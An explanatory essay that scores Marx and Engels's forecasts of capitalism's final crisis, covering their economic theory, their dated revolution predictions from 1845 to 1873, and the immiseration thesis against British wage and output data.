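# The track record of Marx and Engels's predictions of capitalism's final crisis

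## The theory behind the forecasts and how they are scored

Karl Marx (1818–1883) and Friedrich Engels (1820–1895) were German revolutionaries who spent most of their working lives in England and wrote the founding texts of modern communism. They held that capitalism, the economic order in which private owners hire wage workers to produce for profit, would create the conditions of its own overthrow, and that the working class would then replace it with common ownership. Earlier socialists had hoped for something similar, but Marx thought he could show that it had to happen. In the *Preface to the First German Edition* of his main work, *Capital* (1867), he said his aim was to lay bare "the economic law of motion of modern society" and wrote of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results". In his *Afterword to the Second German Edition* (1873), he quoted at length from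 a Russian review, which he presented as a fair picture of his method. The reviewer wrote that the book's scientific value lay in its account of the laws that govern the birth, growth and death of a social order "and its replacement by another and higher one".

Marx offered his forecasts as part of his science, and they can now be checked against more than a century and a half of wages, profits, slumps and revolutions. Most verdicts are harsh. *Marxism and historical predictions* (2017), a post on the blog The Charnel-House, concludes that Marx and Engels were wrong more often than right and that no crisis has yet proved terminal. It adds that the philosopher Karl Popper and the sociologist Raymond Aron used the failures against the theory. In *Foretelling the End of Capitalism* (2020), the historian Francesco Boldizzoni follows such forecasts from Marx and John Stuart Mill to the aftermath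 of the 2008 crash. The University of Oxford's review of the book, *The long history of forecasting capitalism's demise*, notes his generally low opinion of the forecasters. Fred Gottheil published a book on Marx's economic predictions in 1966, which Monsen (1968) reviewed for *The Journal of Economic History*. General verdicts leave open which forecasts failed, which held, and how far each missed.

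### The texts

Marx and Engels wrote the *Manifesto of the Communist Party* for a small workers' organisation, the Communist League, and published it in London in February 1848. It called the fall of the bourgeoisie (the owning class) and the victory of the proletariat (the class of wage workers) "equally inevitable". Marx then spent most of two decades on economics and published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. The rest was still in manuscript when he died in 1883. Engels edited the second volume (1885) and the third (1894).

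Marx's argument that the rate of profit (surplus value divided by total capital) tends to fall is in volume 3 of *Capital*, which appeared 27 years after volume 1. In his 1886 preface to the English translation of volume 1, Engels wrote that the book had ranked for twenty years as an independent work and that people on the Continent often called it "the Bible of the working class". When socialist parties founded their federation, the Second International, in 1889, they knew the theory mainly from the *Manifesto*, volume 1 and Engels's popular writings.

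### Surplus value, accumulation and the reserve army

Marx took from the British economists Adam Smith and David Ricardo the idea that a good's value depends on the labour needed to make it. *Capital Volume One* applies this idea to a spinner's working day. The spinner adds three shillings of value in six hours, and his wage for the day is also three shillings. If he stopped then, his employer would gain nothing, but he works twelve hours, and the employer keeps the further three shillings he adds in the other six. Marx called this surplus value, the value workers produce beyond the value of their wages, and considered it the source of profit.

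Marx calls money spent on machinery and materials constant capital (c), because its value passes into the product without growing. A machine that costs £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days adds £1 a day to the value of what it helps to make, however useful it is. He calls money spent on wages variable capital (v), because workers add more value than they are paid. Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept this account of value today. Most of the forecasts can be scored without it, since they concern things that statisticians count, such as wages, the size of firms and the number of people who work for an employer. The forecast about the rate of profit is harder to score without it.

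Accumulation is the turning of surplus value into new capital. In "The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation", chapter 25 of volume 1 of *Capital*, Marx asks how it affects workers. He first assumes that production techniques don't change, so doubling capital requires twice as many workers. Eventually employers want more workers than there are, and wages rise. But if higher wages reduce profit enough, employers invest less, demand for labour weakens and wages fall back. Marx concluded that wages could never rise far enough to endanger the system.

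As employers mechanise, the organic composition of capital rises. This is the ratio of constant to variable capital, c/v, as it reflects the technique in use. Marx supposes a capital of £6,000, half of it for wages, which grows to £18,000 while the share for wages shrinks to a fifth. The wage fund rises from £3,000 to £3,600, so the demand for labour grows by only 20 per cent while capital triples. In spinning, he estimated that constant capital had risen from half of the total at the start of the eighteenth century to seven-eighths in his own day. He also noted that the physical mass of cotton and machinery per worker had grown many hundred times over, far more than its value, because better technique makes machines and materials cheaper too. This cheapening creates a difficulty for his argument about profits.

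Marx thought accumulation keeps producing more workers than employers need. New capital employs fewer workers in proportion to its size, and old capital sheds workers whenever its owner replaces worn-out equipment with something better. The unemployed and underemployed form the reserve army of labour, whose competition holds wages down. He included in it factory workers between jobs, farm labourers about to leave for the towns, people in very irregular work such as domestic piecework, and, at the bottom, paupers. His example is the English countryside, where wages rose a little between 1849 and 1859 (in Wiltshire from seven shillings a week to eight) after war, railways and mines had drawn labourers away. Farmers brought in machines instead of waiting for more labourers to be born, and soon had a surplus of workers. Marx thought the reserve army shrinks in a boom and swells in a slump, and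 general wages rise and fall in response over a cycle of about ten years. He allowed that trade unions could weaken the effect by organising employed and unemployed together.

### From competition to expropriation

Marx distinguishes two ways in which capitals grow large. Concentration is the growth of each capital through its own accumulation. It is limited by the growth of social wealth, the division of family property and the founding of new firms. Centralisation is the joining of existing capitals through takeover, bankruptcy or the joint-stock company. Larger firms produce more cheaply and ruin smaller ones, and credit lets the winners use other people's money. Centralisation needs no overall growth and can happen quickly. Marx remarks that without it the world would still have no railways. In any one industry, it could continue until only a single firm remained.

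Chapter 32 of Marx's *Capital Volume One* combines these claims. Capitalism began by stripping peasants and artisans of their land and tools. Larger capitalists then dispossess smaller ones: "One capitalist always kills many." As firms grow, production becomes the joint work of large numbers of people who apply science and sell to a world market. A shrinking number of magnates takes all the gains. Misery, oppression and exploitation grow, and so does the revolt of a working class that keeps increasing in numbers and that factory production disciplines, unites and organises. Eventually private ownership holds production back, and "The expropriators are expropriated." Marx expected this change to be far less protracted, violent and difficult than the rise of capitalism, in which a few usurpers had dispossessed the mass of the people, because the mass would now have only a few usurpers to dispossess.

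Marx supports some steps better than others. He gives a detailed mechanism for centralisation and a reasonable one for the growth of the wage-earning class, since more capital on the whole employs more people. He explains growing misery by the reserve army. He offers little beyond the discipline of the factory to explain the step from misery to organised revolt, and chapter 25 gives a reason to doubt that step. There he says that accumulation heaps up "ignorance, brutality, mental degradation" among workers and that the unemployed compete with the employed, and people in that condition might not organise. Chapter 25 also describes no purely economic process that would end capitalism, and in volume 1 capitalism ends through the workers' actions.

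A chain of this sort is also less likely to come true than any single step in it. If it had five steps, each with a 70% chance of coming true given the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Marx could therefore have been right about most of the steps and wrong about the end.

### Tendencies, conditions and dates

"Forecast" covers claims of quite different strength in these texts, and disputes over Marx's record often come from treating one sort as another.

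A tendency is a pressure in one direction that other forces may offset. Marx's general law is that the reserve army and pauperism grow with social wealth, but he adds that, like all other laws, it is "modified in its working by many circumstances", which he leaves aside. A conditional forecast is a claim that one thing will follow if another happens. One example is Marx's remark that wages must ultimately rise if technique stands still, which nobody can test because technique has never stood still. Another is his claim in the 1867 preface that once social disintegration in England "has reached a certain point, it must react on the Continent". A dated forecast names a year, or places the event near enough for readers of the time to check it.

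Defenders of Marx reply to many supposed failures that he described a tendency, and that an offsetting force does not refute a tendency. This is logically correct, but it is a weaker defence than it seems, because the argument of chapter 32 depends on the net result. Workers do not revolt against a pressure towards misery if higher productivity or a trade union has cancelled it. Where Marx builds a later step on a tendency, the forecast should be scored on what happened, with the offsetting forces recorded as the explanation.

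### The method of scoring

The record for each forecast has five entries: the text, its date, the conditions attached, the deadline and the outcome. The date should be when the text was written, if scholars know it, because that determines what the forecaster could have known. Volume 3 of Capital, for example, was published in 1894, but Marx drafted most of it in the mid-1860s. If an author renewed a failed forecast with a new deadline, it counts as a new forecast.

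We give each prediction three separate scores. The trend score records whether the predicted development occurred, the consequence score whether it led where Marx or Engels said it would, and the timing score whether it did so when they expected. The possible scores are true, partly true, false and impossible to score. "Partly true" includes trends that held for some countries or decades but not others. "Impossible to score" applies to claims that depended on a condition that was never met and claims that describe nothing observable.

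A passage from the 1873 afterword illustrates the method. Marx wrote on 24 January 1873 that the universal crisis "is once again approaching", although still in its preliminary stage, and that its reach and intensity would "drum dialectics" into the heads of the upstarts of the new German empire. He attached no condition and set no deadline, but a crisis already in its preliminary stage should arrive within a few years at most. On 9 May the Vienna stock exchange crashed. In September the failure of the bank Jay Cooke & Company started a panic in New York. The speculative boom in Germany collapsed the same year, and a long slump followed in much of Europe and North America. The forecast was right about both the trend and the timing. The predicted effect on the upstarts cannot be scored, since it is half a joke and Marx did not say how to tell whether they had learned dialectics.

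Marx described a ten-year cycle, which he dated from the crisis of 1825, and the last big crisis had come in 1866. Anyone counting forward would have expected another by the middle of the 1870s. The forecast's success supports the claim that capitalism has recurring crises, which not every economist of the time accepted, but it is no evidence that one of them will be the last.

Vague claims can be scored fairly only if the scorer settles what the words mean, from the text and its date, before looking up the outcome. In Chapter 32, Marx writes that the monopoly of capital becomes "a fetter" on production, but he gives no way to measure this. Read one way, a slump confirms the claim and a boom only postpones it. On that reading, no state of the economy could count for or against the claim, so it is neither a hit nor a miss. Schwartz, in *Karl Marx, the Perennial Prophet*, complains that followers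 have reinterpreted the theories until they cannot be refuted. That is true of some followers, but critics can also choose the reading that suits them. Where Marx lists "misery, oppression, slavery, degradation, exploitation", a hostile reader will pick wages, which rose, while a friendly one will pick whichever of the five got worse.

Choosing which forecasts to score can distort the result just as badly. Library Journal's *Foretelling the End of Capitalism*, a notice of Boldizzoni's book, describes the book's first six chapters as a narrative of unfulfilled predictions. That is a proper subject for a history, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from failures alone. If eight of a theorist's twenty forecasts came true, the success rate is 40 per cent, but a critic who collects only the misses will report none right out of twelve, and an admirer who collects only the hits will report eight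 out of eight.

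## Revolutions expected in the near future, 1845 to 1880

Marx and Engels made most of their dated forecasts, which are the easiest to check, before either had worked out the economics of *Capital*. For about thirty years they expected a revolution soon in one country or another, and they usually gave reasons.

### England, 1845

The first dated forecast comes at the end of Engels's *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), which he published at 24 after twenty-one months in the country. He first considered two long-run cases. If American and German manufacturers beat the English, which he thought inevitable within twenty years if nothing changed, most English workers would lose their jobs for good and have to starve or rebel. If England kept its lead, slumps would grow more violent and small owners would become workers, until workers made up almost the whole nation and saw how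 easily they could take power. He expected the slumps to bring on a revolution before either process was complete.

Engels estimated that crises came about every five years and expected the next one in 1846 or 1847. He thought it would probably bring the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices high, and the enactment of the People's Charter. The Charter was the programme of the Chartists, a mass movement that demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and annual parliaments. Engels wrote that "prophecy is nowhere so easy as in England" and predicted that the following crisis, due in 1852 or 1853, would bring a revolution "with which none hitherto known can be compared". He allowed that repeal might delay this second crisis and that foreign competition might hasten it. He also said the revolution would come unless the owners changed course, but then added that even a general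 reform on their part would not help.

The first half of this prediction was fairly accurate. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, after the potato blight and a bad harvest, and a severe financial crisis followed in 1847. But the Charter failed, and the Chartist movement collapsed around the time of its London demonstration on 10 April 1848. There was no general crisis in 1852 or 1853, and England had no revolution.

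In his 1892 preface to a new English edition of *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, Engels explained that he had deliberately left his prophecies in the text. He attributed the one about an imminent English revolution to his "youthful ardour" and thought the real wonder was how many of the others had come true. He also corrected the length of the economic cycle from five years, which he had inferred from the period 1825 to 1842, to ten, with lesser downturns in between, based on the record up to 1868. He counted his prediction about foreign competition as a success that had taken longer than he expected, since France, Germany and above all America were by then breaking up England's industrial monopoly. That seems fair as far as the trend goes, but the consequence he had drawn from it, a majority of workers permanently without employment and driven to revolt, had not followed.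 The Spectator's *A Communistic Prophet*, a hostile review of the 1892 edition, conceded that he had the courage of his predictions as well as of his convictions.

Engels was also wrong about the Charter, which he had expected in 1845 to open the way to revolution. In an article of 1885 that he reprinted in the preface, he wrote that the manufacturers had since enacted much of it themselves, piece by piece, to keep the workers behind the Liberal Party. Voters had a secret ballot, Parliament had dropped the property qualification for its members, and the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 had extended the vote to most men.

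### Germany and France, 1848 to the spring of 1850

In the last section of the *Manifesto* (February 1848), Marx and Engels said they thought Germany was about to have a bourgeois revolution, in which business owners would take power from kings and nobles. They expected it to lead immediately to a workers' revolution, because conditions in Germany were more advanced and its working class more developed than in England and France at the time of their bourgeois revolutions in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

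The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) predicted that a bourgeois revolution in Germany would be followed immediately by a workers' revolution. The first began within weeks. In March 1848 risings in Vienna and Berlin forced the Austrian and Prussian governments to promise constitutions. By the middle of 1849 the princes had recovered control, and no workers' revolution had followed. Engels gave an explanation in his *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* (1895). In June 1848 the workers of Paris fought the troops of the new French republic and lost, and the fight so frightened the owning class in every country that it returned to its alliance with monarchs and nobles. On this account, the strength of the working class contributed to the first revolution's failure, though Marx and Engels had expected that strength to bring about a second revolution quickly. Engels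 also conceded that in 1848 the struggle between the two classes existed, outside England, only in Paris and perhaps a few big industrial centres. Most of Germany therefore lacked the developed working class on which the forecast rested.

Marx and Engels did not change their minds immediately after the defeat. Early in 1850 Marx, by then an exile in London, published three articles on France in the *Neue Rheinische Zeitung Revue*, a journal he and Engels ran, in which he still expected the revolution to revive soon. Engels explained that their model was the French Revolution of 1789 and the rising of 1830. In past revolutions a moderate party usually won first, and a more radical one then won a second victory that secured the gains of the first. France in 1850 seemed to fit this pattern, because big business held power and the peasants and small traders were moving towards the workers.

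In March 1850 the left won by-elections in Paris, and on 31 May the National Assembly responded by abolishing universal male suffrage. No uprising followed. In the final part of *The Class Struggles in France, 1848 to 1850*, Marx attributed this to the 150,000 troops in Paris, timid deputies, newspapers that urged calm and, above all, commercial prosperity.

### Revolution tied to the next crisis

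According to Vygodsky's *The Story of a Great Discovery* (1965), a study of how Marx arrived at his economics, Marx returned to political economy around July 1850 and read widely on prices, banking and past crises. He came to think that the crisis of 1847 had caused the revolutions of 1848 and that returning prosperity had since revived their opponents.

In *Review*, their survey of May to October 1850 for the last issue of their journal, Marx and Engels traced the crisis of 1847 and the recovery that followed. Speculation in British railways collapsed first, followed by the grain trade and then merchants trading with India. British commerce came to a standstill between 22 and 25 October 1847. It resumed when the government suspended the Bank Act of 1844, which had split the Bank of England into two departments with separate reserves. Failures then spread to the Continent, and in February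 1848 revolution broke out in Paris. Britain was already recovering. Its cotton output rose from 475 million lb in 1847 to 713 million in 1848, and its exports for the first eight months of the year rose from £31.6 million in 1848 to £43.9 million in 1850.

Marx and Engels concluded that a real revolution was out of the question while business was so good. "A new revolution is possible only in consequence of a new crisis", they wrote, and they considered the revolution as certain as the crisis. They argued that crises started in England but tended to cause revolutions on the Continent first, because England was the centre of world trade and had more room to adjust. Other exiles, who expected an outbreak any day, denounced the two as traitors to the revolution.

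This forecast was better than the earlier ones because it could be proved wrong. Marx and Engels tied the revolution to an economic crisis, which anyone could recognise, and provisionally dated the crisis to 1852, if the new cycle took the same course as that of 1843 to 1847. They expected New York to collapse first because it was the centre of speculation in ocean steamships and Central American canal schemes.

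The evidence for a link between crisis and revolution was thin, though, because it rested on one case, the crisis of 1847 and the revolutions of 1848. In the same review Marx and Engels described an almost unbroken industrial depression from 1837 to 1842, which had helped make Chartism a mass movement but had not brought down a government in England or France. Their predicted date of 1852 was also weak because, as Engels explained in 1892, they had assumed a cycle half as long as the real one. No crisis came that year.

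### The crisis of 1857

The crisis came in the autumn of 1857, five years late, but it did begin in New York, as Marx reminded Engels on 20 October. They wrote to each other almost weekly that winter, and because the letters were private, they are good evidence of what both men really expected. On 13 November Marx, who was nearly out of money, wrote that he had not felt so "cosy" since 1849. He had just sent the *New-York Daily Tribune* an article arguing from interest rates that the crisis should have come two years earlier, and he thought he could now explain the delay. Two years earlier would still have been three years after the predicted date of 1852.

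Engels was working for his family's cotton firm in Manchester and could watch the slump from the trading floor. On 15 November he reported that about twenty silk manufacturers had failed and that three-quarters of the local spinners were producing for stock because they had no orders. He recalled that he and his comrades had said their time was coming in 1848, but wrote that this time it was coming properly and "now it's a case of do or die". He decided to study the organisation and tactics of the Prussian, Austrian, Bavarian and French armies, and to go fox-hunting, which he considered the best military school.

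He did not want the revolution too soon. He thought the long prosperity had left the masses lethargic and that they needed a period of steady hardship to rouse them. He expected trade to pick up briefly in the spring before a second and decisive blow, and he thought even May or June 1858 would be somewhat early for a rising. In effect, he was forecasting a revolution in the second half of 1858 or soon after.

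Engels's hopes were still rising in December 1857. In his *Letter to Karl Marx, December 11, 1857*, he wrote that overproduction had never been so general, since it now covered grain and colonial goods as well as manufactures, and that this must have tremendous consequences. His *Letter to Karl Marx, December 17, 1857* reports that prices were falling every day. In his *Letter to Friedrich Engels, December 18, 1857*, Marx described working at night until four in the morning. He was drafting the outlines of his economics, the manuscript now known as the *Grundrisse*, and filling three large record books with news of the crisis in England, Germany and France. He wanted to publish a pamphlet on the crisis with Engels in the spring.

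There were few signs of revolt. The strongest that Engels reported from the Manchester district was a mock funeral in the village of Failsworth, where a crowd had hanged a manufacturer in effigy while a weaver dressed as a parson read the burial service. On 24 November Marx complained that Ernest Jones, the leading Chartist still active, was seeking a compromise with middle-class radicals instead of using the crisis to agitate. Marx wrote that Jones should begin by forming a party in the manufacturing districts. England, where Marx thought Europe's crises originated, therefore had no workers' party able to take advantage of a crisis.

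The financial panic was also easing by then. The government had suspended the Bank Act again, so the Bank of England could go on lending. Marx reckoned that the Bank's lending department would otherwise have had to declare itself insolvent the next day, with at most £500,000 in reserve against more than £17 million in deposits. In April 1858 Engels still called an upheaval on the Continent "a virtual certainty", though Marx was by then too ill to write. Trade recovered, the upheaval did not happen, and the pamphlet never appeared.

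The prediction was right about the trend, wrong about the consequence, and five years off on the timing of the crisis. A defender can reply that, under the strict wording of 1850, a crisis is necessary for revolution but need not produce one. On that reading, however, the prediction no longer identifies which crisis should lead to revolution, and any number of crises could pass without one and not count against it. Judging by their letters, Marx and Engels did not read it that way at the time.

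### 1866, 1871 and 1873

Another general crisis came in 1866, when the London finance house Overend, Gurney & Company failed, but it brought no revolution either. Engels later wrote that businesspeople had come to accept the crises of 1857 and 1866 as natural events that always set themselves right in the end. The slump that Marx correctly predicted in January 1873 lasted longer than either, but again workers did not overthrow the government of any industrial country.

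Workers did take power in Paris in 1871, but not because of a commercial crisis. France had just lost a war against Prussia and its German allies. In March, Adolphe Thiers's government set off an uprising when it tried to remove the cannon of the National Guard, the city's citizen militia. The elected council known as the Paris Commune governed until late May, when the French army retook the city and killed thousands. In September 1870, Marx had warned the workers of Paris against an uprising.

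The Paris Commune of 1871 counts against the other half of the 1850 claim, that a new revolution could come only as a result of a new crisis. The crises of 1857 and 1866 had come without a revolution. The Commune, which Engels himself called a proletarian revolution, came five years after the last crisis and was the direct result of a war. Tracing the war back to economic causes would not support the claim, which was about slumps in trade.

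Engels wrote in 1895 that the Paris Commune of 1871 had proved that working-class rule was still impossible, more than twenty years after 1848. The rest of France had left Paris to fight alone. The Commune's members were also divided between followers of Auguste Blanqui, who wanted a small disciplined group to seize power, and followers of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who wanted an economy of small producers and mutual credit. Engels thought neither side knew what to do. He credited Marx with one correct forecast about these events, that the Franco-Prussian War and the Commune's defeat would move the centre of the European workers' movement from France to Germany. In the later 1870s Marx increasingly looked to Russia for an early revolution.

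| Forecast | Made | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis in 1846 or 1847 brings repeal of the Corn Laws and the Charter | 1845 | Five-year cycle; strength of Chartism | Crisis came in 1847 and repeal in 1846; the Charter failed |
| Revolution in England after a crisis in 1852 or 1853 | 1845 | Five-year cycle; workers' growing anger | No general crisis in those years; no revolution |
| Foreign competition breaks England's monopoly within twenty years and leaves most workers to starve or rebel | 1845 | Rapid growth of American industry | Competition came, but later; no revolt |
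| German bourgeois revolution, then a workers' revolution at once | February 1848 | Larger working class than in earlier bourgeois revolutions | The first began in March 1848 and failed; the second never came |
| Early revival of revolution in France | January to March 1850 | Pattern of 1789 and 1830 | None |
| New crisis in 1852, with New York the first to collapse | Autumn 1850 | Course of the 1843–47 cycle | Came in 1857, beginning in New York |
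| Revolution as certain as that crisis | Autumn 1850; renewed in 1857 | Crisis of 1847 had led to 1848 | None after 1857, 1866 or 1873 |
| General crisis approaching | January 1873 | Ten-year cycle | Came the same year |

Marx and Engels were good at predicting slumps, though they often expected them too early, and they foresaw the German upheaval of 1848. None of their forecasts that workers would take power came true.

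### Engels's admission of 1895

Engels reviewed part of this record in March 1895, five months before his death, in his introduction to a new edition of Marx's articles on France. "History has proved us wrong", he wrote, "and all who thought like us."

Engels later conceded that economic development on the Continent in 1848 had been far from ripe for the abolition of capitalism. Since then, large-scale industry had taken root in France, Austria, Hungary, Poland and, more recently, Russia, and Germany had become an industrial country of the first rank. He reasoned that because this growth had happened under capitalism, capitalism must still have had great room to expand in 1848. He also called the way people had fought in 1848 obsolete in every respect, and argued that a small group could no longer take power by surprise on behalf of a majority that did not yet understand its own interests.

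Engels found nothing to change in Marx's explanation of events in France except the expectation of an early revival of revolution. He wrote that the workers of Europe had been divided among many sects in 1848, but now had a single generally recognised theory, Marx's, and formed one international army "marching irresistibly on". He drew much of this confidence from the rising socialist vote in Germany.

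Engels's concession had wider implications than he acknowledged. In the *Manifesto*, he and Marx had treated commercial crises as a sign that production had already outgrown private ownership. If capitalism then had almost fifty years of rapid growth ahead of it, crises were not a sign of that, and Engels proposed no other way to recognise a ripe economy in advance. Even the large movement of 1895 had not yet won. Engels took this as proof that victory had been impossible in 1848, without considering that it might be a reason to doubt that victory would come.

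Engels wrote that the review of autumn 1850 had broken with his and Marx's illusions "once and for all". But their letters of 1857, first published in 1913, show that when the next crisis arrived, they again expected a revolution.

The *Preface to Marx-Engels Collected Works Volume (27)* identifies a recurring idea in Engels's late writings that capitalism had proved more stable than it once appeared and could still develop further. In 1895 Engels judged that the Continent had not been ripe in 1848, because its industry had since grown so much under capitalism. Industry kept growing under capitalism after 1895, so by the same reasoning the Continent was not ripe in 1895 either.

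## The increasing misery of workers

Marx and Engels expected industrial growth, so growth alone did not count against their theory. They also expected workers to lose from it and to revolt as a result. Later writers call this claim the immiseration thesis. Marx and Engels stated it in several ways over about twenty years, and whether it proved correct depends on which version a reader takes as the forecast.

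### What Marx and Engels claimed, 1847 to 1867

In the *Manifesto* (1848) Marx and Engels compared the modern worker with earlier oppressed classes. Some serfs had become townsmen, and some small traders had become capitalists, but the worker "sinks deeper and deeper below the conditions of existence of his own class". He becomes a pauper, they wrote, and pauperism grows faster than population and wealth. They concluded that the bourgeoisie was unfit to rule because it would end up feeding its workers instead of living off them. Marx had adopted Ricardo's theory that wages tend towards the cost of keeping a worker alive. In a speech on free trade in January 1848 he added that even this minimum kept sinking, because workers could always survive on cheaper and worse food.

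Marx had made a milder claim to an audience of workers a few weeks earlier, in the Brussels lectures he later printed as *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849). He said that wages may rise when capital grows quickly, but that profits then rise faster, so the worker is materially better off but falls further behind the capitalist socially. He compared the worker to the owner of a small house who is content with it until someone builds a palace next door.

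Marx illustrated this version with arithmetic in an 1865 address, *Value, Price and Profit*. He imagined a worker who earns three shillings a day and whose employer makes a daily profit of three shillings. If the goods the worker lives on become a third cheaper, the employer can pay him two shillings and keep four. The worker can buy as much as before, but his share of the six shillings has fallen from a half to a third. Marx thought something like this had happened when English factory owners cut wages by ten per cent after the repeal of the Corn Laws. Yet he ended the address by saying that capitalist production generally tended to lower the average standard of wages.

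By the time of *Capital*, Marx had given up the idea of a fixed physical minimum. He now held that the cost of keeping a worker depended partly on history and on what people in a given country had come to regard as necessary. In chapter 25 he wrote that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse". Earlier in the same paragraph he lists harms other than low pay, saying that each improvement in productivity makes the worker more of an appendage to a machine, puts him under a petty despotism in the factory, takes up more of his life and draws his wife and children into work.

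The twentieth-century Marxist economists Roman Rosdolsky and Ernest Mandel argued that in the 1850s Marx dropped the claim that workers' living standards would fall, and that his mature work contains no trace of it. They are right that he no longer needed the claim, but "no trace" goes too far, given how he ended his 1865 address. He also wrote in chapter 25 of *Capital* that accumulation ends in the misery of "constantly extending strata of the active army of labour", meaning people with jobs.

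### How machinery holds wages down

In *Capital*, Marx attributes the pressure on workers to mechanisation, which reduces the share of capital that employers spend on wages. In one of his examples, that share falls from a half to an eighth, so total capital has to quadruple before employers spend as much on wages as before.

Machines displace some workers and also eliminate jobs that young people would later have taken. Many economists of Marx's day argued that a machine also frees capital, which will be used to employ the displaced workers elsewhere. Marx answered that new investment would have created jobs even without the machines. If machines put 100 people out of work and new investment employs 150, demand for labour grows by 50 instead of 150.

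Competition from the reserve army makes employed workers accept longer hours, which reduces the number of workers employers need and so adds to the unemployed. Marx thought that if England cut its working day to a reasonable length overnight, it would have too few workers to keep up its output. Employers also replace skilled men with unskilled ones, and men with women and children. Many factories employed boys in large numbers and dismissed most of them when they grew up. When wages rise, employers have a stronger reason to buy machines, as the English farmers of the 1850s did.

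The argument has two gaps. First, capital may well quadruple, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the outcome. Marx himself says that employment in modern industry rises on the whole, though more slowly than output. Second, machines also make bread, cloth and coal cheaper, so the same money wage buys more. Marx allowed that after a boom wages might settle below, at or above their old level. His theory sets a ceiling on wages, because they must leave enough profit for employers to keep investing, but that ceiling rises as output per worker rises.

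### Three readings

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a year and earns 50. Some decades later, at the same prices, he produces 200 and earns 80. His wage has risen by 60 per cent, but his share of what he produces has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, and the amount left to the owner has grown from 50 to 120. With output at 200, any wage between 50 and 100 would leave him better off than before but with a smaller share.

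A modest gap in growth rates has large effects if it lasts. If wages grow by 1 per cent a year and output per worker by 2 per cent, wages will be 64 per cent higher after fifty years, but a wage share that began at 50 per cent of output will have fallen to about 31 per cent.

On the first reading, increasing misery means that real wages fall. This is the plain meaning of the *Manifesto*, and it is the version most critics test. It had defenders long after Marx, including Maurice Thorez, the leader of the French Communist Party, who argued in 1955 that French workers were growing poorer in absolute terms.

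On the second interpretation, workers' share of output falls whatever happens to their wages. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), moved towards this view in 1899, when he wrote that misery could grow socially, as the gap between workers and owners widened, without growing physically. Rosa Luxemburg, who taught economics at the party's school in Berlin, argued that the fall in the relative wage was a law of capitalism. Rosdolsky and Mandel also took this view.

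On the third reading, increasing misery means increasing insecurity. A worker whose wage rises from 50 to 80 may be better off and still not know whether he will have a job next winter. This reading has a basis in chapter 25 of *Capital*, where Marx says that the higher the productivity of labour, "the more precarious" the worker's existence becomes. Its best-known defender is Engels.

### Engels's objection of 1891

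In June 1891 the SPD executive had a draft of a new programme ready for the party's congress at Erfurt. It sent Engels a copy, according to the editors' note to his *Letter to Karl Kautsky, June 29, 1891*. Engels objected to a sentence saying that the numbers and the poverty of the proletariat constantly increase. In the English version quoted by *New Engels Translation* (1970), he wrote that "put in such an absolute and categorical way, this is not correct". He thought workers' organisation and growing resistance would most probably act as "a certain barrier" against the increase of poverty. What was certainly increasing was "the uncertainty of existence", and he wanted the programme to mention it. The programme adopted at Erfurt named insecurity but also kept the claim of growing misery.

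The 1970 notice in a British socialist journal presents this passage as an explanation of what Marx had always meant, and as an answer to people who think he expected workers to become paupers. The passage shows what Engels thought in 1891. But in 1848 he and Marx had written that the worker "becomes a pauper", so Engels was correcting that earlier claim as well as a careless draft.

It is not clear how far Engels had changed his mind. His *Preface to Condition of the Working Class in England*, published the year after the objection, reprinted his 1885 article, which gave a much darker picture. There he recognised permanent improvement for only two groups, the factory workers whose hours Parliament had limited and the members of the great trade unions, such as engineers, carpenters and bricklayers. For the great mass of workers, he wrote, misery and insecurity were "as low as ever", if not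 lower. He argued that any improvement had soon disappeared as the unemployed, displaced farm workers and new machinery drove wages back to the old level.

Other Marxists also argued that organisation could limit workers' misery. *Studies in socialism* (1906) contains a reply to Eduard Bernstein, the SPD writer who proposed dropping the expectation of collapse. The reply points out that Marx called the Ten Hours' Bill, the 1847 law that limited factory hours, the victory of a principle, and that he thought organised workers could counteract the downward pressure of capital. This is a fair account of Marx's view, but it weakens his forecast in chapter 32 of *Capital* that misery and organisation would grow together. If organisation holds misery back, misery should fade as organisation grows.

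### British wages from 1780 to 1900

Marx and Engels took most of their evidence from Britain, which also has the longest record of industrial wages. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein made new estimates of manual workers' earnings and the cost of living from 1770 to 1870. After allowing for unemployment, the number of people each worker supported and the costs of town life, he concluded that a typical working-class family was less than 15 per cent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

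Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared Feinstein's wage estimates with estimates of British output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
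| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Engels therefore described the England of 1844 fairly well. Real wages had barely moved for a lifetime while output grew, and Allen named the period after him. But by the time *Capital* appeared in 1867, wages had been rising for a generation. At the rate in the last row, they rose by about half between 1860 and 1885, the year of Engels's article. If only a quarter of workers, starting from the average wage, had shared in that rise, their pay would have had to nearly triple in 25 years. It is much more plausible that wages also rose for many of the workers Engels thought had gained nothing.

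The workers' share of national income followed the same course. Allen calculated total wages by multiplying the average wage by the number of people at work, and counted the income left after wages and land rents as profit. Labour's share was about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century, fell to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level by 1900. Capital's share more than doubled, from 20 per cent to over 40. The second reading therefore holds for Britain before about 1850 but fails for the following half-century, the period Marx and Engels were forecasting.

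In Allen's model, the new techniques of the industrial revolution first raised demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits grew while wages stagnated. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and by the middle of the nineteenth century investment had caught up with what the new technology required. From then on, wages rose with output. This challenges a core part of Marx's argument, that labour-saving machinery would keep cancelling any upward pressure on wages. If Allen is right, Marx and Engels wrongly expected the wage stagnation of early industrialisation to be permanent.

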